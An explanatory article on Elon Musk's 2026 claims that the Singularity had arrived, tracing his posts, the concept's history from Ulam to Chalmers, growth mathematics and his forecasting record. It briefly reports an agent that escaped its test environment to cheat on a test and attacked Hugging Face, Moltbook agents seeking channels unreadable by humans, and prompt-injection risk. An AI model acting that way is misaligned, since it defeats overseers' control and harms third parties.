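# Elon Musk's claim that 2026 is "the year of the Singularity"

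## What did Musk post, and what was he reacting to?

Elon Musk owns the social network X and heads the AI company xAI, the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. On 4 January 2026 he wrote on X that "We have entered the Singularity" and that "2026 is the year of the Singularity". He repeated versions of the claim until at least the end of November.

The Singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast to predict or control. Definitions differ, and Musk's claim is stronger under some than others. Nearly every discussion of the Singularity also mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in essentially every intellectual field. People usually imagine AGI arriving first,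 superintelligence some time later, and the Singularity following from superintelligence, but Musk did not keep to that order.

Much of what Musk reacted to in 2026 was the work of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The most capable models come from a handful of companies known as frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Musk's own company, xAI. He was therefore commenting on a field in which he competed, on a platform he owned.

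Much of the AI industry also talks on X. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) reports that researchers and technology executives had gathered there long before Musk bought it. He completed the purchase a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the people who then began competing with each other were already talking there. They are a tiny part of X's audience, which in January 2026 was about 125 million daily mobile users, fewer than its rival Threads had. Most of Musk's remarks on the Singularity are replies of a few words to someone in this group. Newspapers then quoted these replies to readers who had never seen the posts he was answering.

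### The posts of 4 January

In one of these replies, Musk wrote "We have entered the Singularity", which was his whole answer according to SmarterX's account of the exchange. He was responding to David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had written that he had done more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Holz added that he could sense the limitations but knew that "nothing is going to be the same anymore". Pa Rock's blog post *Has the Singularity Arrived?* (2026) gives the time of Musk's reply as 3 a.m. on 4 January, without naming a time zone.

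Holz was describing what one skilled person got done over a holiday. His report is striking, and he had no obvious stake in praising a coding tool, since his company, Midjourney, sells pictures. But he said nothing about machines smarter than people or progress that nobody can foresee. Musk added the claim about the Singularity himself, without explaining it.

The date and context of the other post are less clear. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) quotes both sentences but dates them only to "earlier this year". The best evidence for the date is a link in Dan's *2026-01-05 Daily Ai News* (2026), a daily digest of AI talk on X. X gives every post a number that encodes when it was posted, and the number in that link corresponds to 15:08 UTC on 4 January. If Pa Rock's 3 a.m. is a clock time in the mainland United States, Musk posted "the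 year of the Singularity" between four and seven hours after his answer to Holz. It is unknown what, if anything, he was replying to, because neither Electrek nor Dan gives an earlier post. Dan sets the post beside a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, but the pairing is Dan's and is not evidence that Musk had Amodei in mind.

Musk also claimed different things in the two sentences. "We have entered" describes something that has already happened. "The year of" is largely a forecast, because all but four days of the year were still ahead. It is the only statement Musk wrote about the Singularity in 2026 that has an end date.

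### What coding agents could do that winter

Holz's holiday coding owed much to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer describes in ordinary language what the program should do. The agent then reads the existing files, writes or changes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, often for many rounds, before returning the work. With earlier assistants, programmers typically asked for a few lines at a time, then ran and fixed the code themselves.

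Dan quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the newest models, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had "just cleared a threshold of utility in software engineering". A sudden jump in usefulness is plausible even if the models improve smoothly, because a modest gain in reliability can turn an agent from a toy into a tool that a professional leaves running. Suppose a job takes fifty steps and one uncorrected mistake spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about one such job in thirteen. At 99% per step, it finishes three in five. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

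The post that most shaped the mood came from Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, a day before Holz wrote. Google had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, software that coordinates many AI agents across many machines. Dogan gave Claude Code a description of the problem and, as SmarterX quotes the post, "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The thread drew millions of views.

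Dogan's framing accounts for some of that contrast. Dogan mentioned that there were various options and that not everyone at Google was aligned, so people there presumably spent part of the year arguing, which a coding tool can't shorten. Someone who has worked on a problem for a year can also describe it unusually well, and a good description is most of what an agent needs. But Dogan's public praise still carries some weight, because it came from a senior Google engineer and was for a product made by Anthropic, a Google competitor.

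Others gave similar accounts that week. *2026-01-04 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2026) cites Arohan, a former distinguished engineer at Google and Meta, who reckoned that such tools would have squeezed the first six years of his career into months, and would cut the time a newcomer needs to learn a large codebase from months to days. It also reports Yuchen Jin's view that a tenfold speed-up in every part of a doctorate would have cut Jin's from five and a half years to one. Jin had spent half of that time coding, a quarter writing and a quarter reading. By January, programmers had mostly seen a speed-up in coding, and if only the coding had gone ten times faster, the doctorate would still have taken about three years.

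They were frank about the defects. The models gave different answers on different runs, so careful users ran a task several times and kept the best result, or asked the model to check its own work. Carlos Perez, also featured in Dan's digest, warned that once code takes almost no effort to write, the bottleneck is finding someone who can tell whether it is right. According to a comment that Willison (2026) published on his blog on 2 January, Claude Code would transform the whole technology industry and split it between people who care about getting a result in front of users and people who program mainly for the craft.

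All of this testimony carries some weight because it comes from people well placed to judge their own trade, but they were also enthusiasts writing for other enthusiasts, and nobody in these exchanges had measured anything. It also covers only programming. The link between Holz's holiday and the Singularity is probably that AI is built by programming, so if AI speeds up programming, it may speed up the making of better AI. Musk may well have meant this, but he didn't say it in his reply to Holz.

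### The claim was older than the posts

Musk had said the same thing before Christmas, so coding over the holiday cannot have been what persuaded him. He said it in a nearly three-hour interview with Peter Diamandis and Dave Blundin, the hosts of the podcast Moonshots, recorded at Tesla's factory in Texas on 22 December 2025 and published on 6 January. The conversation fits the December date. Musk calls 2026 "next year", Diamandis cites a survey from mid-December, and Musk mentions having come straight from his Monday Starship engineering review; 22 December was a Monday.

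Well into the talk, according to the transcript by The Singju Post (2026), Musk tells his hosts that saving for retirement will be pointless in ten or twenty years. Blundin remarks that nobody can predict how this will unfold, because AI will be improving itself. Musk answers, "It's called singularity for a reason," and adds that he does not know what happens after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which no outside observer can see. Diamandis thinks that Ray, evidently the futurist Ray Kurzweil, has put the Singularity much too far off, and asks Musk for his own timeline. Musk says, "We're in the singularity." Diamandis agrees at once, and Musk and Blundin compare the moment to being on a roller coaster at the top of its climb, just before the drop.

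A few lines later, Musk says he expects AGI in 2026. So by his own account, AGI had not yet arrived when he declared that the Singularity had begun, although AGI is usually expected to come first. His claim makes sense only if "the Singularity" means the whole period of upheaval, including the approach to it. The roller coaster image suggests he meant something like this, since the car is already on the track but has not yet dropped.

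In December, Musk based his claim mostly on impressions. He told his hosts that he was on the court while others had courtside seats, and that developments in AI still astonished him, sometimes several times a week. He also gave many examples of what AI could not do. It could not yet do rocket engineering, though he thought it probably would within a year, and Tesla's humanoid robots were not yet building other Tesla robots. He said it would be nice to hand chip design over to AI, but Blundin, who had tried to design a circuit with it a couple of weeks earlier, reported that this was "not happening yet".

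Unpredictability is the only property Musk himself attached to the word "singularity" in this interview. Yet in the same conversation he predicted when AGI would arrive, when AI would outdo all humans together, and when the first robots would outclass the best surgeons. Those predictions seem to conflict with the claim that we are already in an unpredictable period. Musk could coherently reply that he can foresee the near future but nothing after it. But then the unpredictable period is still ahead, and it is too early to say "we're in the singularity".

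In the Singju Post, Musk's remark is a short, casual aside in answer to a question about dates. Retellings made it more dramatic. The podcast's makers put it in the opening clip. In the transcript under Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline* (2026), it comes directly after "I call AI and robotics the supersonic tsunami", a line from a different part of the conversation. The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported that Musk declared "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return.

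Musk was making such claims before December. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, points out that Musk more or less made the claim in 2025 and was saying similar things as far back as 2017. In another post, which Blaze Media covered in *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained*, Musk placed the world "on the event horizon of the singularity", which stops just short of saying we have "entered" it. January's posts are therefore better read as a continuation of these claims than as a sudden change of mind.

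### From Moltbook to mathematics

The next occasion came within the month and involved Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had released OpenClaw, which was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. It could manage its owner's calendar, browse, shop, read files, write emails and send messages through services such as WhatsApp. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) describes Moltbook posts ranging from tips on automating Android phones to complaints about a human owner, including one in which a bot claimed to have a sister. The post that alarmed people most was a call for private spaces where agents could talk without any server or human able to read their messages.

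On Friday 30 January, Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, wrote "We're in the singularity" about Moltbook, and Musk replied "Yeah". The next day Musk wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in reply to a post by Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder who had once run AI at Tesla. Musk added that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

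That second sentence makes more sense alongside the December interview, in which Musk proposed measuring civilization by the share of the Sun's output it captures, a yardstick known as the Kardashev scale. By his rough figures in The Singju Post's transcript, about half a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and people use around 1% of the energy they could use here, which works out to about five trillionths of the Sun's output. On that scale, everything on Earth counts as very early, and still would after any amount of progress in AI. So the phrase may be less of a retreat from "entered" than it sounds.

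Moltbook was poor evidence for Musk's claim. Ma notes that people may have written some of its most sensational posts, or told their bots to write them, and bots had talked to each other on social media before. In a Guardian passage quoted by Pa Rock, Samuel Woolley, a University of Pittsburgh professor who studies bots, objected that such agents are mostly reflections of people, built by human engineers and trained on human data, and that most of them run on mundane automation. Karpathy doubted that a coordinated machine uprising was under way, but he thought a network of agents on this scale was unprecedented and its knock-on effects hard to foresee. He was sure that it was "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale". An agent on Moltbook reads text from strangers and may also have access to its owner's mail and files, so a stranger can try to hide an instruction in the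 text, which could do harm even if the agent's intelligence is far from superhuman.

In March Musk again discussed AI improving itself, and predicted that Tesla would be among the companies to make AGI. On 22 July he replied to a post listing recent events in AI with "We are in the Singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). One event on the list involved an agent running on two OpenAI models. In an attempt to cheat on a test, it had broken out of the company's closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed both skill and a failure of control. Someone who takes the Singularity to mean machines outrunning their makers might count the failure as the better evidence, but Musk did not indicate which item on the list had prompted his reply.

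On November 22, in a reply to the science communicator Liv Boeree, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The same words head *Elon Musk*, a post by Mark (2026) on the Investment Watch Blog. Read literally, Musk's claim goes far beyond anything he had written in January. Superintelligence includes AGI and more, so it implies that the AGI he had been expecting in December had arrived and that AI had already surpassed it. "Unequivocal" rules out the softer reading that AI is superhuman at some things and hopeless at others.

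Musk used the same greeting that day for something much smaller. According to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a Free Republic forum post relaying a report by Ticker News, he said "Welcome to the singularity" about a claim that version 15 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software, was 25 times safer. The post gives no baseline for that figure. Even if the figure is right, a large gain in road safety would be a major achievement for one specialized system at a task most adults can perform, and would not show whether machines surpass people across the board. The claim also comes from Musk's own company and concerns its own product.

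Six days later, Musk again agreed with someone else, replying "Yes" to a video about mathematics problems that AI had solved. RT en Español's *Elon Musk coincide* (2026) said in its headline that Musk agreed the era of the singularity had arrived. RT defined the singularity as the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses the human intellect and begins to perfect itself. The solved problems are far better evidence of AI surpassing the human intellect than a chat forum or a car, since the best human minds had tried these problems and an expert or a computer can check the answers. They are at most indirect evidence that AI can improve itself. We can't tell from Musk's one-word reply whether he accepted RT's definition, the video's, or neither.

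### What moved and what stayed fixed

| Date | Musk's words | Stage | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | "We're in the singularity" | Under way | A question about timelines |
| 4 January 2026 | "We have entered the Singularity" | Entered | Holz on coding |
| 4 January | "2026 is the year of the Singularity" | This year | Unknown |
| 30 January | "Yeah" | Under way | Moltbook |
| 31 January | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" | Very early | Moltbook |
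| 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | Under way | A list of AI events, with a security breach |
| 22 November | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Arrived | A post by Boeree |
| 22 November | "Welcome to the singularity" | Arrived | Tesla's driving software |
| 28 November | "Yes" | Arrived | Solved mathematics problems |

The stage Musk describes does not advance steadily from one statement to the next. His statements up to July are compatible if the Singularity is a long process, since people could have entered it and still be in its early stages. His statements are harder to reconcile if it is a point, as it is usually defined, because a point can be passed only once, and Musk was still welcoming people to it in November, more than ten months after announcing that they had entered. Reading it as a process is more charitable and probably right, but then "we are in it" gives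 a listener very little idea of how far along things are.

The occasions for the posts vary even more than the stage does. Fast coding, bots chatting online, a break-in, safer cars and mathematical results have little in common except that each was in the news and involved AI. A defender of Musk could fairly say that a general transformation would produce signs in many areas at once. The signs also became weightier on the whole, since checkable mathematics in November is more serious than Moltbook, a chat site for bots, in January. But Musk responded to both in much the same way, so a reader who saw only his replies could not have told that the mathematics deserved more attention.

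In the statements in the table, Musk never says what would count against his claim. Marcus complains that, so far as he knows, none of the executives who talk about the Singularity has defined it, and that nobody except him even bothered to ask. The definitions attributed to Musk are other people's paraphrases. In Blaze Media's piece, the radio host Glenn Beck takes him to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and society changes fast and unpredictably, and LaPresse offers a similar definition. Either could be turned into a test with some work. Musk's forecast of AGI in 2026 can be checked when the year ends, but even a clear failure would not refute the larger claim, because he told Diamandis and Blundin that the Singularity had already begun when, by his own account, AGI was still to come.

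## What does "the Singularity" mean, and how could anyone tell?

Musk has not defined the term, so anyone testing his claim has to borrow a definition from an earlier writer, and those writers disagreed about what the Singularity is.

The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a usable value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and has no value at zero. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. The trend seemed to lead to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them.

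That passage is not about thinking machines. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was superhuman intelligence, an idea he took from someone else.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good brought in the machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people had a machine that was good enough, they could put it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good's paper of 1965 gave the argument its famous form. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills in a step that Good left out, and the whole then runs like this:

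1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person can.
3. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design one better than itself.
4. That machine can design a better one in turn, and so on, until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

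Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong. A machine that is better at design than the humans who built it can probably improve on their work, unless they had already reached the limit of what is possible. But an explosion also requires each machine to be enough of a better designer than the one before. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers's example of how the thesis might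 fail is that the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine then still builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

The argument is also only about what machines could do. Chalmers adds that it holds if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster, active prevention or disinclination to continue. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often drop when they quote him.

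Good's 1965 machine beats everyone at everything, while his 1959 machine only has to be good enough at design. Chalmers similarly suggests that programming ability alone might be enough. If people can build systems that program better than they do, and those systems can build better programmers again, then programming ability explodes, along with any other abilities that improve with it. Those might include science but not wisdom or happiness. The distinction matters for 2026 because an explosion could begin with a machine that is still poor at many things, and a machine could surpass everyone without starting an explosion if the gains shrank fast enough.

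### The wall, the merger and the date

Vinge had used the word "singularity" for this in a 1983 opinion article, but the essay that spread it was a talk for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In it, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Musk's 2026 falls inside that window, four years before it ends.

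The idea's link with unpredictability also comes from Vinge. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", because he thought people could no more foresee what greater minds would do than an animal could foresee the human world. Writers who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". He listed four ways to get there: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

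The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the Singularity centers on people merging with their machines, so that they survive as part of it. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the merger around 2045. He reached these dates largely by extending trends in computing.

In 2010 Chalmers sorted the uses of the word into three senses. In the loosest, technology changes ever faster and has unpredictable consequences. In the strictest, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers considers the middle sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, to be the core one. Musk's claim is very easy to accept in the loosest sense, as it would have been in most years since Ulam wrote. His talk of an event horizon in December 2025 is closest to Vinge's idea. RT en Español interpreted his "Yes" in November 2026 to mean AI that begins to perfect itself, which is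 Good's idea.

Chalmers was much more cautious about dates. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat better than even, and wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or before 2040. Two of the bolder forecasts he lists have passed their dates. Good's was the end of the twentieth century, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's was 2021, which he named in 1996 and later disowned. Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 are still open.

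### Exponential growth never reaches a singularity

Whether a process leads to a mathematical singularity depends on how its growth feeds back on itself. Let A be the ability of the best AI, scaled to start at 1, and let k be 0.1 per year.

If ability (A) grows in proportion to itself, then dA/dt = kA, and growth is exponential. The solution is A = A₀e^(kt), so at k = 0.1 per year, ability reaches about 2.7 times its starting level after ten years.

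Now suppose that more capable AI also raises the growth rate, because it does some of the research. If the rate is proportional to ability, it equals kA, so dA/dt = kA². This is hyperbolic growth. Under this equation, 1/A starts at 1 and falls by k, or 0.1, every year, so it reaches zero after ten years. A is therefore 1/(1 − kt), which goes to infinity as t approaches ten years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
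|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

Musk calls progress in AI "exponential", but exponential growth doesn't imply a singular date, because an exponential curve has a finite value at every date. Even Vinge, who made the word "Singularity" famous, wrote of "an exponential runaway", though strictly an exponential curve has no singularity. It also has the same shape everywhere, so a quantity that doubles every seven years takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from one million to two million. The "knee", where the curve seems to turn upwards, moves when someone redraws the graph on a different scale. Anyone can choose a level that matters, such as human ability, and work out when an exponential curve will cross it, but the date depends on the level they choose. Kurzweil's 2045 is a date of this kind.

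On a hyperbolic path, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if one takes five years, the next takes two and a half, and the one after that one and a quarter. Yudkowsky made an argument of this form in 1996: computing speed doubles every two years of work, but once AIs do the work at the new speed, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers points out that physics would stop this well short of infinity, though perhaps not before machines had far surpassed people. So when a formula reaches infinity at some date, we can safely conclude that it will fail by then, either because something astonishing happens or because growth slows down.

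The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart when the exponent is only slightly above 1. If it is 1.1 instead of 2, so that dA/dt = kA^1.1, the curve reaches infinity in year 100. After ten years it stands at 2.87, against 2.72 for the exponential, which never reaches infinity. No measure of AI ability is good enough to distinguish the curves by a gap that small. Economists and AI researchers have built models of how strongly AI speeds up its own research, and much of what those models predict depends on this exponent.

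### A singularity that was due in November 2026

An earlier forecast, based on hyperbolic growth, happened to give the same year as Musk's. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

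Von Foerster's model was serious, but the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern (2026) adds in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and always kept up the pretense when critics wrote in.

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for people, because people can communicate and cooperate. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, contrasts people, who can think, with bacteria, which double every few hours in ideal conditions. A larger human population finds more ways to feed itself and escape danger, so its growth rate rises with its size. This gives the same hyperbolic equation as before, with population in place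 of ability.

They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. The typical error was about 7%. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026. They even worked out that Charlemagne, had he known the formula, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

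At the start of 1960 there were 66.87 years to go. Dividing 179 billion by 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 2.79 billion, close to the real population of roughly 3 billion. At the start of 2026 only 0.87 of a year was left, and the same calculation gives 205 billion, which is 25 times the estimated population of about 8.16 billion. WTOP's *The world population will be 8.09 billion on New Year's Day* (2024) reports the US estimate of 8.09 billion for the beginning of 2025, after the world gained 71 million people in a year. Another year of the same growth gives about 8.16 billion at the start of 2026, which fits the projection of 8.2 billion for July in the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

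A small error in the date can't explain a miss of that size. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, but moving doomsday to 2032 and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged still gives 29 billion people for January 2026.

The formula failed because the growth rate stopped rising with the population. It implies growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% by 1994 and more than 100% by January 2026. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) shows that growth peaked in the 1960s and that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. By 2024 the population was growing by 0.9% a year. People kept finding ways to feed themselves, as the model assumed, but they chose to have fewer children. This was disinclination, the mildest of Chalmers's defeaters. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that holding the population steady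 would require roughly halving the birth rate. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues from the closing discussion of von Foerster's paper that he expected some such limit to intervene.

The formula still seemed right decades after the feedback had stopped. The real population was already above the curve in 1960 and was growing faster than the curve required, so slowing growth took a long time to bring it below the curve. In 1987 *Science* carried an item headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Stuart Umpleby lists among the follow-ups to the paper. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead in 1994. By then the growth rate had been falling for about a quarter of a century. A test for a singularity therefore needs to track the growth rate as well as the level, whether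 the quantity is people, output or scores on AI tests.

Hyperbolic growth can happen, at least for a while. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko) uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population growth became hyperbolic around 1700, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. This growth lasted a few centuries and then stopped. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) attributes it to a loop in which more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people, and suggests that AI might revive the loop by turning money into researchers. A person takes decades to raise and train, while a program can be copied in minutes if someone has the computers to run it. This is the best reason to take a hyperbolic forecast about AI more seriously than one about population, though the copies still have to be good enough to do the research.

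### Five tests

Between them, the definitions and the mathematics supply five things to check.

1. Machines surpass the best people at every intellectual task. This is Good's ultraintelligent machine without the word "far", so it is a lower bar than the "unequivocal super intelligence" that Musk announced in November. One important kind of intellectual work at which the best people still win is enough to fail it.
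2. AI improves AI with little human help. This is the core sense of the word for Chalmers. People must be doing little of the work, and the gains must not shrink away from one generation to the next.
3. The economy accelerates. Von Neumann and Ulam had talked about changes in the way people live, and Vinge expected progress to become much more rapid once superhuman minds drove it. Steady growth is only exponential, even when it is fast, so the growth rate itself has to rise. The economist William Nordhaus has worked out what else the statistics should show.
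4. People lose control. Vinge expected a change "beyond any hope of control". A single agent that gets loose for a weekend is an accident. To pass this test, AI systems that matter would have to be beyond anyone's power to stop or redirect.
5. The near future becomes unpredictable. This is Vinge's wall, and the property Musk mentioned in his December interview.

These need not all happen at once. A firm could hand its AI research over to AI years before the effect showed up in national accounts, and people could lose control of a system that was far from superhuman. The test of self-improvement deserves the most weight because the explosion would bring about the rest.

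Speed complicates the test of ability. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from the strong kind, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. Chalmers likewise does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. When Claude Code reproduced a year of work at Google in an hour, it was superhuman in the weak sense at most, since the Google engineers had already solved the problem. A result that the best people had tried and failed to get is better evidence of strong superhumanity.

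The tests also differ in how good their measures are. Intelligence, unlike output and population, has no natural unit. Chalmers concedes that if an explosion shows up on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it does not. Benchmark scores can be rescaled in the same way. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks also has a maximum score, so even a real explosion would appear on it as a curve that flattens out. A sudden jump or a plateau on one benchmark is therefore only weak evidence for or against an explosion.

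### Why unpredictability and merger settle nothing

Unpredictability is a poor test because people have always been bad at prediction. Von Foerster's formula missed by a factor of 25 because growth slowed down, and there were no superhuman machines at the time. Good was wrong about the twentieth century because AI progressed more slowly than he expected. Forecasts can fail whether change is slow or fast, so a year full of surprises does not show that a greater intelligence caused them.

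Vinge's wall doesn't help with the date either, because he wrote that science fiction writers had already run into it by 1993. If feeling unable to foresee the future is enough, the Singularity began more than thirty years before Musk announced it. Vinge also thought that radical ideas were becoming commonplace faster than before, but he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

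A strict version of the test would require that sensible people can no longer say anything useful about the next year or two. Much of life in 2026 is too predictable to meet that standard. Extending 2024's population growth in a straight line gives the U.S. Census Bureau's figure for July 2026. The bureau also projects that population will peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, 66 years away. That projection may well be wrong, and AI is one of the things that could change it, but an uncertain forecast can still be useful. AI itself did become hard to foresee, but the tests of ability and self-improvement measure that more directly. Unpredictability is at best a symptom of a singularity, and it has too many other causes to be a test by itself.

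Kurzweil's merger can be set aside for a similar reason, since neither a strict nor a loose reading of it makes 2026 special. On the strict reading, people do a large part of their thinking with machinery joined to their brains. That was nowhere near true in 2026, and Kurzweil did not expect it until 2045. None of the events known to have prompted Musk's posts involved such a merger either, although he co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. On the loose reading, people with computers can do what no unaided person could, which was already true decades before 2026. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence.

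### A gradual singularity may have no moment of entry

Vinge wrote that the Singularity would "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far" and might surprise even the researchers who set it off while adjusting some parameters. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. People wouldn't need to argue about whether such a sudden event had happened.

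Other people mean something much slower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, speaks of a "gentle singularity". Even Chalmers, who writes of an explosion, requires only that each step from human-level AI to superintelligence follow "within decades", though he thinks that years would not be an unreasonable guess. It is hard to say when such a gradual Singularity begins. AI overtakes people at one task after another, and experts argue about each. People do a shrinking share of AI research, and where to draw a line is a choice. A Singularity could still happen without a precise starting point.

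Even when a curve really does end at a definite date, there is little warning. If von Foerster's formula had held, each person would still have had about 660 square metres of land in January 2026, ten and a half months before the end. That would have fallen to 15 square metres a week before the end and about two on the last day. Someone who declared in January that humanity was running out of room would have been right, but others could reasonably have disagreed.

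Musk's favourite image for the Singularity, a black hole's event horizon, has the same difficulty. According to general relativity, an astronaut who falls into a very large black hole feels nothing special on crossing the horizon. It is a definite point of no return, but no measurement inside the spacecraft reveals it. If the Singularity has a horizon like that, the claim that "we have entered" it could be true even though nobody, including Musk, could know it.

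People usually date such changes afterwards. Establishing an acceleration takes several years of figures, because one good year may be noise, and the population curve shows that even thirty years of agreement with a formula can mislead. By December 2026, people can check progress on each of the four remaining tests and whether it was faster than in earlier years. But to be "the year of the Singularity", 2026 would have to stand out from both 2025 and 2027, and if growth keeps speeding up, every year will look slow compared with the next.

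## How good is Musk's forecasting record, and what did he stand to gain?

Musk offered no evidence with most of his posts about the Singularity, so readers had little to go on except his judgment. He has been making dated predictions about self-driving cars and AI for about ten years, and enough of those dates have passed to give some idea of how good his judgment is.

### The dated forecasts

The outcomes below are as of 6 December 2026.

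| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| Every year, 2019 to 2025 | Full self-driving | End of the same year | Missed seven times |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI exceeds all humans together | 2029 | Not yet due |
| December 2025 (Moonshots, published 6 January 2026) | AGI | End of 2026 | Open until 31 December |
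| December 2025 (Moonshots) | AI exceeds all humans together | 2030 | Not yet due |
| 22 January 2026 (Davos) | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Not yet due |
| 22 January 2026 (Davos) | AI smarter than humanity collectively | 2030 or 2031 | Not yet due |
| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk made the April 2024 forecasts in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. According to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024), he had previously expected "full" AGI no earlier than 2029. He brought the date forward because he reckoned that the computing power devoted to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every nine months, in addition to software breakthroughs.

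Only one of the AI forecasts in the table has come due, "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025, and Musk's own later words show that it was wrong. Three weeks after the deadline, he spoke with Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, Musk said that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of 2026, and in 2027 at the latest. He would hardly have said that if such AI already existed. Judging the forecast by his own words avoids having to decide what "smarter" means.

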